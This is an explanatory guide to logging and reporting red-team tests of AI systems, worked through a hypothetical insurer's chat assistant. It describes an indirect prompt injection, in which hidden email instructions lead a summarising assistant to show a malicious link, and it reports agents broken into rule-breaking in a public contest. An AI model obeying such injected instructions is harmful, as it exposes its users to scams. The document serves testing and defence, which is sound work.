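# Recording and reporting red-team results for AI systems, and what those results can measure

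## What red teaming an AI system produces, and who reads the results

Red teaming an AI system means probing it in a structured way, by hand or with software, to find harmful or unwanted behaviour. The red team writes inputs that it expects to cause trouble, logs the system's responses, and reports the weaknesses it finds. In OpenAI's developer documentation, *Red teaming* presents the practice alongside ordinary quality tests, as a way to look for misuse and high-risk failures that those tests may not expose. The work produces a log of attempts, a list of weaknesses and often a percentage. People who never saw the testing then use these results to make decisions.

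### From war games to chat assistants

Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace the term "red teaming" to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red for the enemy. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, used the same colours in its Cold War simulations, with red for the Soviet Union. In the 1980s the US National Security Agency began having independent evaluators attack its own classified systems as an intruder would and report the vulnerabilities they found. The wider computer security field then adopted the method.

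Large language models (LLMs), the text-generating models behind chat assistants, widened the scope of red teaming. Microsoft founded its AI Red Team in 2018 to look mainly for security flaws. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) reports that the team has since spent more and more of its effort on harmful content, such as hate speech or encouragement of self-harm. A security tester plays an attacker, whereas an AI red teamer may also play an ordinary user who means no harm and gets a harmful answer anyway. In one Microsoft operation, testers wrote to a chatbot as people in distress to see how it would respond. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPT-4o, a model that can hold a spoken conversation, sometimes imitated the user's voice when answering,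 a failure that testers found could happen without an attacker.

An agent is an AI system that acts through tools, for example by reading mail, running code or making payments, so the harmful result a red team finds can be an action instead of a sentence. Bullwinkel and colleagues give the example of an assistant that summarises a user's email. A scammer sends the user a message with hidden instructions, the assistant follows them, and the user sees a malicious link. Security specialists call this an indirect prompt injection. Microsoft's automated red-teaming tool therefore checks what an agent's tools return as well as what the agent writes.

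The proper scope of red teaming is still disputed. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) argues that AI red teaming is a specialised branch of security red teaming, and that AI testers who work apart from the older profession neglect the ordinary software around the model. Majumdar and colleagues go further, arguing that red teaming began as a way to question a plan before anyone carried it out and has shrunk to hunting for flaws in finished models. The complaint about neglected software has some merit. In one application that processed video, Microsoft's testers found the weak point in an outdated media component outside the model, and a log of prompts sent only to the model would not provide evidence about such a component.

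### People, software, or both

Ahmad and colleagues distinguish manual, automated and mixed methods. In manual testing, people write the inputs and assess the replies. According to *What is Red Teaming?* (2023), a set of case studies from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, OpenAI recruited 41 outside researchers and professionals from fields such as chemistry, law and healthcare to red-team GPT-4.

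In automated testing, software writes the test questions and often assesses the answers. The Forum's example is Google DeepMind's work on Gopher, an earlier language model. One model wrote roughly 500,000 questions, far more than a team of testers could write by hand. Gopher answered them, and a scoring model picked out the offensive answers, which were a small share of the total.

OpenAI combined human and automated red teaming for DALL-E 3, its image generator. Human testers found gaps in the safeguards, including some that let the system produce images suited to misinformation. OpenAI then had GPT-4 generate many more prompts from the testers' own, and used a GPT-4 classifier to check whether the system refused or rewrote the bad requests.

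Automated tools let red teams run many tests, but people notice harms that nobody had thought to list. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed practitioners in China and found that 11 of 15 red teamers had high hopes for automated tools but did not rely on the ones available. The sample is small and from one country, but Microsoft's team, which builds such tools, also reports limits. It found that a language model can recognise hate speech well enough, but a specialist needs to assess medical or weapons-related answers.

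### One attempt, from input to finding

In a hypothetical case, a health insurer plans to add a chat assistant to its website to answer members' questions about cover and claims. The assistant runs on an outside developer's model. The *target system* is everything under test: the exact model, its settings, the insurer's standing instructions to it, the filters, and tools such as a claims lookup. The combination matters because the same model can behave differently in another product. Microsoft had more than 20 experts test GPT-4 by itself, then more than 50 test Bing Chat, the search assistant built on it. Testers in the second round started from the first round's list of risks and still found new ones.

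A tester at the invented insurer writes as a member with chest pain who wants to know whether her plan will pay for an emergency visit. This message is the input. The assistant's output tells her to get approval before she goes. The *judge* is the person, rule or model that decides whether an output counts as harmful. Here the judge is a nurse, who marks the reply as harmful because her written rule covers any reply that could delay emergency care. The log now holds one *attempt*, meaning one logged try at eliciting unwanted behaviour. It would still have been logged as an attempt if the assistant had told the member to call an ambulance.

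Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, write the same chain in symbols. A target system *L* with configuration *φ* turns a prompt *P* into a response *R* = *L*(*P*; *φ*). The judge *J* assigns the pair (*R*, *P*) a 1 for success or a 0 for failure. Whether an attack counts as successful therefore depends on the configuration and the judge as well as the prompt, and another nurse applying a different rule might have recorded a 0.

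Ahmad and colleagues write that a key challenge for the company after a round of testing is working out whether an existing policy covers each example. If none does, the company has to decide whether to write a new policy or change how it wants the model to behave.

Suppose the tester tries 12 wordings of the chest-pain message and five of them produce the same bad advice. The team merges the five into one *finding*, a distinct weakness that one or more successful attempts support. A report that confuses the 12 attempts, five successes and one finding can make a system look much better or worse than it is. The difference between these counts grows with scale. Zou, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, collected 1.8 million attacks on agents in a month-long public contest, of which over 60,000 made an agent break its rules. The number of distinct weaknesses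 behind those 60,000 successes is presumably much smaller.

Findings map part of the *risk surface*, the ways a system can cause harm or be made to cause it. How much a single finding matters depends on the harm. One wrong answer about chest pain could injure someone. For weapons risks, Anthropic argues in its contribution to the Frontier Model Forum's case studies that one alarming output is not enough, because a model would have to be precise and reliable over many subtasks to add much to the danger.

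Teams often condense the log into an *attack success rate* (ASR), the share of attack goals that the judge counts as achieved under stated test conditions. If the invented insurer's team set 20 goals, including delayed emergency care, and achieved four, the ASR is 4/20, or 20%. Microsoft's automated tool instead divides successful attacks by all attacks, which would give 5/12, or about 42%, for the emergency-care goal alone.

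### Why a single run settles little

In conventional security testing, the same technique on the same input usually gives the same result. Generative systems produce their replies partly by chance, so a prompt that fails on one try may succeed on the next, as Microsoft warned security teams when it published its red team's early lessons.

If the chest-pain message brings the harmful reply in one run out of five, a tester who sends it once will see a safe reply 80% of the time. A tester who sends it five times will still see only safe replies about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). A harmful reply on the first try proves that the system can produce it, but doesn't show how often it will. Bullwinkel and colleagues list this frequency among the things a red team does not know after a success. When they tested an image generator for gender bias, they sent each prompt 50 times and labelled the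 pictures by hand. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, also concluded from its experiments on agents that repeated attempts may give more realistic results.

The *reproduction rate* is the share of reruns of a recorded input that produce the harmful result again. A *reproducibility identifier* is a recorded value, such as a request ID or a model version, that lets someone locate or rerun an attempt.

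### The readers and their decisions

Red-team results go to people with different powers, and each of them has something different to decide.

| Reader | Decision | At the invented insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers | What to fix, and in what order | Rewrite the assistant's instructions, or route emergency symptoms to a fixed reply? |
| Product owners | Whether to launch | Open the assistant to members next month, or hold it back? |
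| Executives | Which remaining risk to accept | Can the company live with a rare wrong answer about emergency care? |
| Outside developer of the model | Whether the model itself needs changing | Would other customers' products give the same advice? |
| Auditors | Whether the company's account of its testing holds up | Can an outsider trace and rerun the attempts in the log? |
| Regulators | Whether the company has met its duties, and whether to step in | Did the insurer know of the danger, and what did it do? |

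The roles in the table often overlap in practice. At Microsoft the red team only identifies risks, and product teams have the staff to fix them. But several of the practitioners whom Ren and colleagues interviewed attacked the system, wrote up the results and also proposed repairs to other departments. Testing also tended to happen after the product was built and just before release, which leaves a product owner little choice except to launch or delay. Readers also have their own interests. One contractor recalled that managers, angry at his team's success, ordered the attacks to stop: "They want the blue team [the defence] to win." This is one man's account, but anyone who writes a red-team report can expect some readers to react in a similar way.

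A well-tested product can still launch with problems. Microsoft credits its weekly red-team sprints on Bing Chat with helping people there make better-informed decisions. The Decoder, a technology news site, found Bing Chat an odd example, since it gave abusive replies after launch and Microsoft had to restrict its use. Outsiders can't easily tell whether the testers missed the behaviour or the managers heard about it and went ahead. Only a record of what the testers reported, and to whom, would show which happened.

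Readers outside the company usually get less information. OpenAI publishes summaries of its red teaming in system cards, the documents that accompany its major models. Organisers of public contests share more. Those who ran the contest reported in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) gave each AI company the attack data on its own models, and gave the full dataset to CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute.

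### Microsoft's guide, and two kinds of claim

Much of the common advice on keeping and reporting these records appears in Microsoft's *Planning red teaming for large language models (LLMs) and their applications*. Microsoft wrote the guide for customers who build products on Azure OpenAI, its cloud service for OpenAI's models, and publicised it alongside lessons from its own red team, a release covered in SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Shares Guidance and Resources for AI Red Teams*. Microsoft's training material also refers newcomers to the guide, and Ahmad and colleagues, writing for OpenAI, cite Microsoft's Azure guidance among the red-teaming practices that companies have published. The guide recommends that testers log a unique identifier for each input and output, where one exists, so that others can reproduce the example. It also recommends that reports warn readers not to take examples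 as a measure of how widespread a harm is. Microsoft offers both recommendations as working practice, without experiments to back them, so readers have to judge them by the reasons for them.

The guide calls the two activities that the warning separates identification and measurement. *Identification* means showing that a harm can occur, and how. *Measurement* means estimating the harm's *prevalence*, which is the share of real use, in a stated unit and period, in which it occurs. The invented insurer's red team has identified a harm, because it can produce a message that the assistant answers with advice to wait for approval. To measure that harm, the insurer would have to estimate, for instance, the share of one month's conversations with members in which the assistant gives such advice to someone who describes an emergency.

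## What to record for every attempt and every finding

The claims a red team can make after testing depend on what its testers recorded during it. In the invented case, the health insurer now runs a full *campaign*, which is one planned round of testing against one target system. Eight testers make 2,400 attempts. The judge marks 90 of the outputs as harmful, and the team merges those 90 into 12 findings.

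The insurer keeps one campaign record, 2,400 attempt records and 12 finding records. Each attempt record includes the campaign's number, and each finding record lists the attempts that support it. An auditor can then trace a finding back to the messages testers typed. An engineer who sees a harmful reply can check whether a colleague is already working on it.

### The fields, and what each is for

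Testers can show a colleague what happened by recording the five items in Microsoft's guide for each example: the date, the input, the output (as a description or a screenshot), a unique identifier if one exists, and anything else worth noting.

OpenAI asks its outside testers to record more. Ahmad and colleagues list the common elements: the prompt and output, or the whole conversation; the category of harm; a risk level, such as low, medium or high; and notes on how the tester chose that level. They expect these records to grow as systems hold longer conversations and call other tools. If the invented assistant looks up a claim and then gives a member the wrong answer, an engineer needs the result of the lookup to tell whether the model misread the data or the data were wrong.

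Neither list includes the tester's name or a verdict on failed attempts, and neither separates the attempt from the finding. The table below adds the two missing fields and sorts all the fields into the three records.

| Record | Field | What the team later uses it for |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign | Scope, including what the team left out | Telling "tested, nothing found" from "never tested" |
| Campaign | Instructions to testers | Explaining why some harms fill the log and others are missing |
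| Campaign | Testers' backgrounds and time allowed | Judging whose knowledge the results reflect, and how hard people tried |
| Campaign | Versions and point of access | Checking that the results apply to the product that launches |
| Attempt | Date and time | Matching the attempt to a version and to server logs |
| Attempt | Tester | Asking questions later, and spotting one person's habits |
| Attempt | Goal | Counting successes for each goal |
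| Attempt | Full input and output, with tool results | Judging again, rerunning, and testing a repair |
| Attempt | Identifier | Locating the attempt in the developer's systems |
| Attempt | Verdict, score and judge | Calculating success rates and checking the judge |
| Finding | Linked attempts | Showing the evidence |
| Finding | Harm category | Grouping findings and choosing a specialist |
| Finding | Policy breached | Deciding whether to enforce a rule or write one |
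| Finding | Severity, with reasons | Ordering the repairs |
| Finding | Owner and status | Following the repair to its end |

### The campaign record

Most of the campaign record exists before testing starts, because it consists largely of the testers' instructions. Microsoft suggests that these cover the purpose of the round, the features under test and how to reach them, the kinds of problem to look for, how long each person should spend, how to record results and whom to ask for help. The insurer can file the instructions unchanged and add the testers' names and the versions they used.

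The record needs to identify the version tested as well as the model's name, because developers sometimes give red teams an early model without its safety measures. Ahmad and colleagues warn that such a model does not represent the safety of the product people will use. The record also needs to include the point of access. Microsoft's guide advises teams to report which endpoints they tested (an endpoint is the address at which software reaches a model), and to consider testing again on the real product if they used something else. If the developer updates the model halfway through the invented campaign, the insurer records the new version and the time of the change, so that the date on each attempt shows which version was tested.

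An early Anthropic project shows why the instructions given to testers and the testers' backgrounds should be recorded. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) published 38,961 attacks by 324 American crowdworkers on chat models of that time. The models had been trained partly on computer code, yet nobody in the dataset asked for a harmful program. Ganguli and colleagues suggest that this was because they recruited few specialists who would think to ask for one, and because their instructions didn't mention code. A reader with only the log might conclude instead that the models were safe in this respect.

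About 50 of the workers produced roughly 80% of the attacks. A dataset that looks like the work of hundreds of people therefore mostly reflects the ideas of a few dozen. Readers can discover this only if the record of each attempt identifies the tester, by name or code.

### Failed attempts and the denominator

Testers are tempted to save only their successes, since a safe reply looks like nothing to report. But a rate needs a denominator. In the invented campaign, 90 harmful outputs from 2,400 attempts make 3.75%. If the testers had saved only the harmful ones, the team would have 90 rows and no means of telling whether they came from 100 attempts or 10,000. (This is a share of what testers tried, so it is no estimate of prevalence.)

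Automated testing can have the same problem. In an example from *reading the results*, part of the manual for garak, an open-source scanner that NVIDIA maintains, a model gave 17 acceptable outputs out of 20, a failure rate of 15%. The scanner records the whole run in one file and only the failures in another, called the hit log. Someone who received only the hit log would see three bad outputs but couldn't calculate the failure rate without the total number of outputs.

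Records of failed attempts also show what the team tested. If no finding concerns dental claims, the invented insurer's product owner will want to know whether testers sent 300 messages on the subject or none. After a repair, engineers can compare the assistant's new replies with the recorded safe ones to check whether it has started to refuse ordinary questions it used to answer well.

Some attempts neither succeed nor fail, because the connection drops or the reply is too garbled to judge. If the team counts these as failures, the system looks safer than the evidence supports. Adding a third verdict, "undetermined", with a reason, avoids this problem and takes almost no extra work.

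The team also has to define an attempt in the campaign record. In Anthropic's project, an attempt was a whole conversation, usually of one to four turns. At each turn the worker saw two possible replies and picked the more harmful one, so a four-turn attempt gave the model eight chances to fail. A team that counted every message as an attempt would get a much larger denominator from the same conversations. The invented insurer counts one conversation with one goal as one attempt, and its testers see one reply at a time.

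### How much to ask of testers

Every field takes time to fill in, and how much depends on which record it is in. One extra minute on each of the invented insurer's 2,400 attempts takes 40 hours. The same minute takes an hour and a half on the 90 harmful outputs and 12 minutes on the 12 findings. This is the best reason to keep three records instead of one wide spreadsheet. Severity, policy and owner take thought, so they belong on findings. The target's settings stay the same for weeks, so someone should write them down once.

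Microsoft's guide warns against overwhelming testers with data collection, and the experience of Ganguli and colleagues gives that warning some support. They asked workers to rate how harmful each reply was and how easily someone could act on it, but saw no clear signal in the ratings and left them out of their results. They also asked for a short description of the planned attack before it began, which seems more worthwhile. The description was meant to keep workers to one topic, but it also records the goal before anyone knows the result, so a tester can't decide afterwards that whatever the model produced was the goal.

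Reviewing a red team's log takes time and exposes people to harmful material they didn't write. Ganguli and colleagues gave reviewers a preview with a warning, let them skip a conversation, and surveyed them about their mood after every ten tasks. Saving the full text behind a warning is a better compromise than saving only a one-line description of the output. The description would spare reviewers more, but nobody could use it to judge the output again or compare it with a later reply.

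If something must be left out, the free-text notes on failed attempts are the easiest to omit. The record should still include the goal, input, output and verdict, even for uninteresting attempts.

### Spreadsheets and automatic logs

A shared spreadsheet is often the simplest tool, according to Microsoft's guide, and it lets testers borrow ideas from each other and avoid repeating work. This is reasonable for eight people who type their own messages, but it has drawbacks that the guide doesn't discuss. Testers who copy text by hand truncate it or forget to record failed attempts, and testers who read each other's successes tend to keep trying whatever worked recently.

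Software can record the attempt as it happens. Three open tools do so in different ways.

PyRIT, the toolkit Microsoft's red team uses for automated attacks, comes closest to the attempt record described above. According to the *memory data types* page of Microsoft's documentation, PyRIT stores each piece of a message with an identifier, a time, its place in the conversation and an error status such as "blocked". When PyRIT disguises a prompt, for instance by translating it, it keeps both the original and the altered text. It stores scores as separate entries, each with a written rationale and a note of what produced it. A result entry records the attacker's objective, the outcome (success, failure or undetermined) and, optionally, a reason. Users can also attach their own tags to every prompt, as Microsoft's *Memory Labels and Advanced Memory Queries* explains, so a team could tag each one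 with its campaign and tester. The documentation lists no standard field for an owner or the progress of a repair.

Inspect, the testing framework of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), records later corrections better. UK AISI's *Log Files* describes one log for each task, containing the settings, the overall results and every sample's input, output and score. The log is saved in a compact format by default, or as readable text. When a reviewer changes a score, Inspect keeps the old value beside the new one and can store who changed it and why. A reviewer can also replace a tag such as "needs_qa" with "qa_passed", and the log keeps that edit too. However, by default Inspect saves the raw requests and responses exchanged with the model only for the first few calls and for errors, unless the user asks for all of them.

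The scanner garak gives each attempt an identifier and a status, which shows whether garak never sent the prompt, received a reply but did not evaluate it, or finished the evaluation. According to garak's *Reporting*, the file also totals the outputs that passed and those that garak evaluated, and separately counts those it could not score. Some totals count evaluations rather than distinct outputs, so if two detectors each check the same 20 outputs, the pooled total is 40.

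These logs include failures that people forget to write down, but they cover only what passes through the tool. PyRIT won't record a question that a tester types into the insurer's website. Microsoft's guide recommends testing through the real product's interface as far as possible, so most teams that follow it will need both automatic logs and manual records. In the invented case, a test copy of the website saves every conversation automatically, and the testers add only the goal, the verdict and any notes to a shared spreadsheet.

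### Merging duplicates into findings

A log usually contains many versions of the same attack. Some of Anthropic's crowdworkers, who were paid by the task, reused a template that asked for an insulting term for a certain group, starting with a certain letter, and changed only the group and the letter. Several of the 22 practitioners interviewed for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) noted that the prompts in a large attack dataset may differ by only a few words.

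DefectDojo's *Garak (LLM vulnerability scanner)* describes how the platform, which tracks security flaws, merges garak's results. DefectDojo groups failures that share a probe (the type of attack), a target and a detector into one finding, which records the number of failures and the highest severity among them. To recognise the finding in a later scan, it compares the probe, the goal and the model name. It ignores the prompt and the reply, because their text varies from run to run, and the severity, because the worst example in one scan may be milder than the worst in the next. If it compared these too, it would keep reporting an old weakness as new.

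This works for repeated scans, but it groups failures by the test that produced them rather than by their cause. Two probes that exploit the same gap in a filter become two findings, and one broad probe may combine unrelated faults into a single finding. The method also starts from garak's hit log, which records only failures, so the total number of attempts has to come from the full report.

People can use more judgement when merging outputs into findings. The invented insurer puts two harmful outputs in the same finding if one repair would probably stop both. Advice to stop a heart medicine and advice to stop an antidepressant go together, because a single rule about treatment should prevent both. Advice to seek approval before an emergency visit stays separate. Merging must never delete or overwrite an attempt, so that the team can split a finding and reassign its evidence if the engineers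 later discover that the testers guessed wrong about the cause. The campaign record should also state the merging rule, because a different rule might have turned the same 90 outputs into eight findings or 20.

The list of categories also needs room for cases that don't fit. When Ganguli and colleagues had reviewers label conversations with up to two of 20 topics, the reviewers often chose "Other". If many cases end up in "Other", the team should read them and add categories to its list.

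### Grading severity

Severity describes how bad the consequences would be if the harm reached someone. It determines which repairs come first, so the reasons matter as much as the grade. An engineer who sees only the grade "high" can't tell whether the tester feared an injury or bad publicity.

Some tools grade the severity of findings automatically. In *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*, Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers (2026) describe one that their company, Dreadnode, sells. It scores how completely the target complied with the attacker's goal, from 0 to 1, then combines that score with the category of harm to set the grade. At 0.9 or above, harmful content is graded critical and bias is graded high. Lower scores receive lower grades, with cutoffs at 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. A human reviewer can overrule the grade, and the system records the change.

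A score like this is quick to produce, but it measures how far the assistant complied with an attacker's goal, which is a poor guide to how much harm the answer could do. A member who innocently asks about her medicine has no such goal, and the answer may still put her in hospital. DefectDojo's grades also start from a detector's score, and many of garak's detectors look for particular words and return either zero or the maximum. DefectDojo notes that most real failures therefore land in the upper grades, so the grades can't be used to decide which to fix first.

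Scales that name the consequence are more useful. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), a study of how to judge chatbots' replies to people at risk of suicide, raters could label a reply as best practice, suboptimal with low potential for harm, or high in potential for harm. They could also mark the question as not relevant. The invented insurer adopts a similar scale. "High" means a member who followed the advice could suffer serious injury or death, "medium" means a lesser injury or a substantial loss of money, and "low" means inconvenience or offence. The scale leaves out frequency because nobody has measured it at this stage.

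### When reviewers disagree

People can rate the same attack differently even on a well-defined scale. Ganguli and colleagues had three reviewers judge each of 1,000 of their conversations, in which the attackers had already rated their own success from 0 to 4. Agreement among all four people was low, with a Fleiss's kappa of 0.32. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the ratings to success (3 or 4) or failure, and reached 0.55 at best without the attacker's own rating. The researchers described the overall agreement as poor to fair.

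Kappa corrects for agreement that would arise by chance:

κ = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ)

Here *P*ₒ is the observed share of agreement and *P*ₑ is the share expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The correction matters a lot when harm is rare. In the invented campaign, 3.75% of outputs are harmful. Two reviewers who marked replies at random, each calling 3.75% of them harmful, would agree about 93% of the time, almost always on "harmless". If two real reviewers agreed on 95% of the replies, their kappa would be only about 0.31. Reviewers with 95% agreement may therefore seldom agree on which replies are harmful.

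The crowdworkers' ratings are old, and Anthropic deliberately let them decide what "harmful" meant. Trained specialists with written criteria don't always agree more closely. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three psychiatrists used a shared rubric to rate 360 AI replies about mental health on eight factors. Their agreement ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 on a related measure, where 1 also means perfect agreement and researchers usually want at least 0.40. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. Interviews suggested that each psychiatrist was applying a coherent view of good care, including how directive a chatbot should be, so averaging their scores would hide a real clinical dispute.

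Agreement among clinicians was much higher in the suicide-risk study, at about 0.77. The two studies used different material and perhaps different statistics, so the gap proves little by itself. Still, it is plausible that people agree more easily on a reply's potential for harm than on its general quality, which is another reason to name consequences in the scale.

Reviewers sometimes disagree only about where to draw the line between success and failure. In *Anecdoctoring* (2025), a study of automated attacks across languages and countries, two people scored each sample, and a score of 4 or more counted as a success. Agreement was 0.962 on the American sample and 0.650 on the Indian one, where one reviewer scored very cautiously. Lowering the cutoff to 3 raised agreement on the Indian sample to 0.985. The cutoff can also change the reported success rate. *What Counts as Attack Success?*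 (2026) applied two common cutoffs to the same set of scores and got rates of 4.6% and 1.3%. If a log keeps only "harmful" or "not harmful", nobody can tell later that the cutoff caused the difference. The attempt record should therefore include each reviewer's original score, with the cutoff stored in the campaign record.

Only a few replies tend to be hard to judge. The same study ran eight automated evaluators over 1,040 replies. All eight agreed in rejecting 918 and accepting 10. They disagreed on the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 replies that people had labelled as successes. A team with limited time should therefore get second opinions on borderline replies. It should also check a small random sample of the apparently safe ones, since two reviewers can make the same mistake.

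When annotators disagree, someone still has to settle the verdict. In *Who Pays the Price?* (2026), a study of attacks on web agents, the annotators discussed every case on which they were not unanimous until they agreed. This gives a single final label, but they may have agreed only because one annotator was forceful. It is safer to record each annotator's original verdict alongside the agreed one, with the reason for the decision.

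### A complete record: finding F-07

In finding F-07 of the invented campaign, the assistant tells a member to stop taking a prescribed medicine. The testers tried 60 times to elicit this harmful advice and succeeded nine times. The table shows the finding, the campaign details and the clearest of the nine successful attempts.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| **Campaign C-01** | |
| Scope | Questions about cover, claims and medicines; English only; payments excluded |
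| Instructions | Version 2, on file; testers write as ordinary members and as people trying to trick the assistant |
| Testers and time | Eight people, including a nurse and a pharmacist; three weeks |
| Versions | Assistant build 14, with the model's dated version and settings on file; test copy of the website |
| **Attempt A-1187** | |
| Date and tester | 11 March, 14:20; tester 5, the pharmacist |
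| Goal | Get the assistant to advise a change of treatment |
| Input | A member's plan no longer covers her blood thinner, and she asks what to do until her appeal is decided (full text saved) |
| Output | The assistant tells her to stop taking it until the appeal is decided, and to mention this at her next doctor's appointment (full text saved) |
| Identifier | Request ID, saved automatically |
| Verdict | Harmful. Nurse: high potential for harm. Claims manager: low, because the reply mentions a doctor. A physician decided for the nurse |
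| **Finding F-07** | |
| Linked attempts | A-1187 and eight others, out of 60 attempts at this goal |
| Harm category | Unsafe medical advice |
| Policy breached | The assistant must not advise members to start, stop or change a treatment |
| Severity | High. Stopping a blood thinner suddenly can lead to a stroke, and the next appointment may be weeks away |
| Reproduction rate | Not yet measured |
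| Owner | Lead engineer for the assistant |
| Status | Open; temporary fixed reply for questions about stopping medicines |

The claims manager's dissent is useful to the engineer, even though the physician overruled it, because it shows that a mention of a doctor can make dangerous advice look acceptable. A repair that only adds "ask your doctor" to each reply would leave the harm in place. Under the insurer's rule for the status field, the owner can mark the finding as repaired, but only a tester who has rerun the recorded inputs can close it. If the company decides to leave the problem unrepaired and accept the risk, the status becomes "accepted", with the name of the executive who accepted it.

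## Making a finding reproducible: identifiers, settings and repeated runs

The record of finding F-07 in the invented campaign lists its reproduction rate as "not yet measured". The lead engineer who owns the finding opens attempt A-1187 and pastes the pharmacist's message into the test copy of the website. The assistant replies sensibly, telling the member to keep taking her blood thinner and ring the doctor who prescribed it. The engineer can't tell from one safe reply whether a colleague has repaired the fault, her copy of the assistant differs from the pharmacist's, or the assistant gives the bad advice only some of the time.

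"Reproducing" a finding can mean three things. *Locating* means finding the original exchange in the logs, which proves it happened. *Rerunning* means sending the same input to the same system under the same settings, which shows how often that input leads to the harm. *Rewording* means getting the same kind of failure from a different message, such as a son asking about his father's heart tablets, which shows how far the weakness extends.

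Microsoft's guide recommends logging a unique ID, but the ID only helps an engineer find the attempt. To rerun it, the engineer also needs the full input and a description of the target system exact enough to rebuild that system.

| Value to record | Job | Its limit |
|---|---|---|
| Finding, attempt and conversation numbers | Locating | They work only in the insurer's own records |
| Request IDs, and the time with its time zone | Locating | They lead nowhere once the developer deletes its logs |
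| Model version, as the developer's system returned it | Rerunning | The developer may retire the version, or change what the name refers to |
| Endpoint | Rerunning | The address can stay the same while the system behind it changes |
| System prompt in full, with its hash | Rerunning | The hash reveals a change but can't restore the text |
| Sampling settings, and the seed if there is one | Rerunning | Some models accept neither |
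| Filter version | Rerunning | An outside developer may not disclose it |
| Full text of retrieved documents | Rerunning | A link may lead to a newer version |
| Tool calls, their results and the starting state | Rerunning an agent | The team can't always reset outside services |
| Goal, harm category and policy breached | Rewording | Someone still has to judge whether a new failure is of the same kind |

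### Locating the original exchange

The engineer can follow the invented insurer's numbers from F-07 to A-1187 and then to a saved conversation, but needs a request ID to find the same exchange in the developer's systems. According to OpenAI's *API Overview*, the company's servers attach a unique ID to each response, and customers can send their own ID with each request. If a connection drops before any reply arrives, support staff can use the customer's ID to check whether and when the request reached OpenAI. Each customer ID has to be unique, so the insurer could label its requests A-1187-1, A-1187-2 and so on.

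One message from a member can set off several requests, such as a call to the model, a check by a filter and a claims lookup, so the record needs the ID of each one. OpenAI also asks customers who report a problem for the endpoint, the model and the time with its time zone. A-1187 gives the time as 14:20 but has no time zone, so a developer on another continent might search the wrong hour.

OpenAI presents these IDs as an aid to troubleshooting with its support team. They don't replace a saved copy of the input and output.

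### Rebuilding the target system

Some model names are aliases that point to whichever version the developer currently prefers, so the name alone may not identify the version tested. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) shows that the company updated the model behind "chat-latest" four times between 24 June and 24 November 2026. A tester who logged only that name in July and reran the input in December would be testing a different model. OpenAI advises customers to pin a fixed version and run their own tests on it.

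A model's behaviour can also change while its name stays the same. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September 2026, and on 25 September it fixed a fault in the way they received images. It advised customers who use images to rerun their evaluations, but the changelog gives no new names for the corrected models. If a tester had found on 23 September that one of them misread a photograph of a pill bottle, only the date would show that the attempt came before the fix.

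The *system prompt* is the standing instructions that the insurer gives the model. Microsoft notes that developers often revise such instructions in response to feedback, and that AI systems change faster than conventional software. A *hash* is a short code calculated from a text. Changing even one comma produces a different code, so comparing hashes is a quick way to check that two attempts used the same instructions. The insurer should also keep the full text, including anything the website inserts, such as the date or the member's plan.

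*Sampling settings* control how the model chooses its words. The best known is *temperature*, which makes unlikely words more likely to appear when it is set higher. Testers can't always set it. For example, GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, doesn't accept a custom temperature. In that case the record should state that the setting was fixed, because a blank could also mean that the tester forgot to record it.

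Some values are worth copying from the response as well as the request. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, a technical reference page, says that the company may process a request in a different service tier from the one the customer chose. The response also includes the reason the output ended, such as "content_filter" if a filter removed material or "length" if the reply reached its size limit. If the invented assistant's advice about a blood thinner breaks off before a warning, the engineer needs to know whether the model left the warning out or reached the limit before writing it.

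Many assistants also search a collection of documents and add the relevant passages to the prompt. In A-1187, the assistant might have retrieved a page about the plan's drug list. If the insurer rewrites that page in April, the same question will produce a different prompt. Saving the text of the retrieved passages avoids this problem.

Longer conversations are harder to reproduce because the assistant's earlier replies are part of the input to its later ones. If a tester starts again from the first message, the assistant may answer differently, and the tester's second message may no longer make sense. The tester can instead supply the recorded conversation up to the tester's last message and generate only the final reply. Repeating this shows how often the failure recurs without variation in the earlier replies, but the rate applies only to conversations that have reached that point. The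 record should state which method the tester used.

Findings about agents are even harder to reproduce, because agents change their environment as they run. Suppose the invented insurer later lets its assistant file appeals. In the first run, the assistant files one for the test member. The second run then begins with an appeal already open, and that alone may change how the assistant behaves. The team has to restore the accounts, files, messages and permissions to their starting state before each run.

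The record of an agent run has to include every tool call and result in order. OpenAI's service for running agents lets customers replace an agent's tools mid-session, so the tools available at the start may differ from those available when the failure occurred. The service also compacts long histories automatically, so the text the model receives may differ from the full transcript. For GPT-6 Astra, automated monitoring of agent work can stop a conversation for review. A run that ends this way should be recorded as "undetermined", since it shows little about what the agent would have done next.

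### When the logs expire or the model disappears

An ID only identifies a record stored elsewhere. If the developer deletes its logs after some weeks, nobody will be able to use the ID in the insurer's spreadsheet to retrieve the exchange, and the insurer's own copy will be the only evidence.

Stored prompts can also disappear. OpenAI's *Deprecations* announced that on 30 November 2026 the company would shut down its evaluation platform and its reusable prompts feature, which let customers save prompts on its platform. OpenAI told customers to move the prompts' contents into their own code. A team that had logged only a prompt's ID would lose the input.

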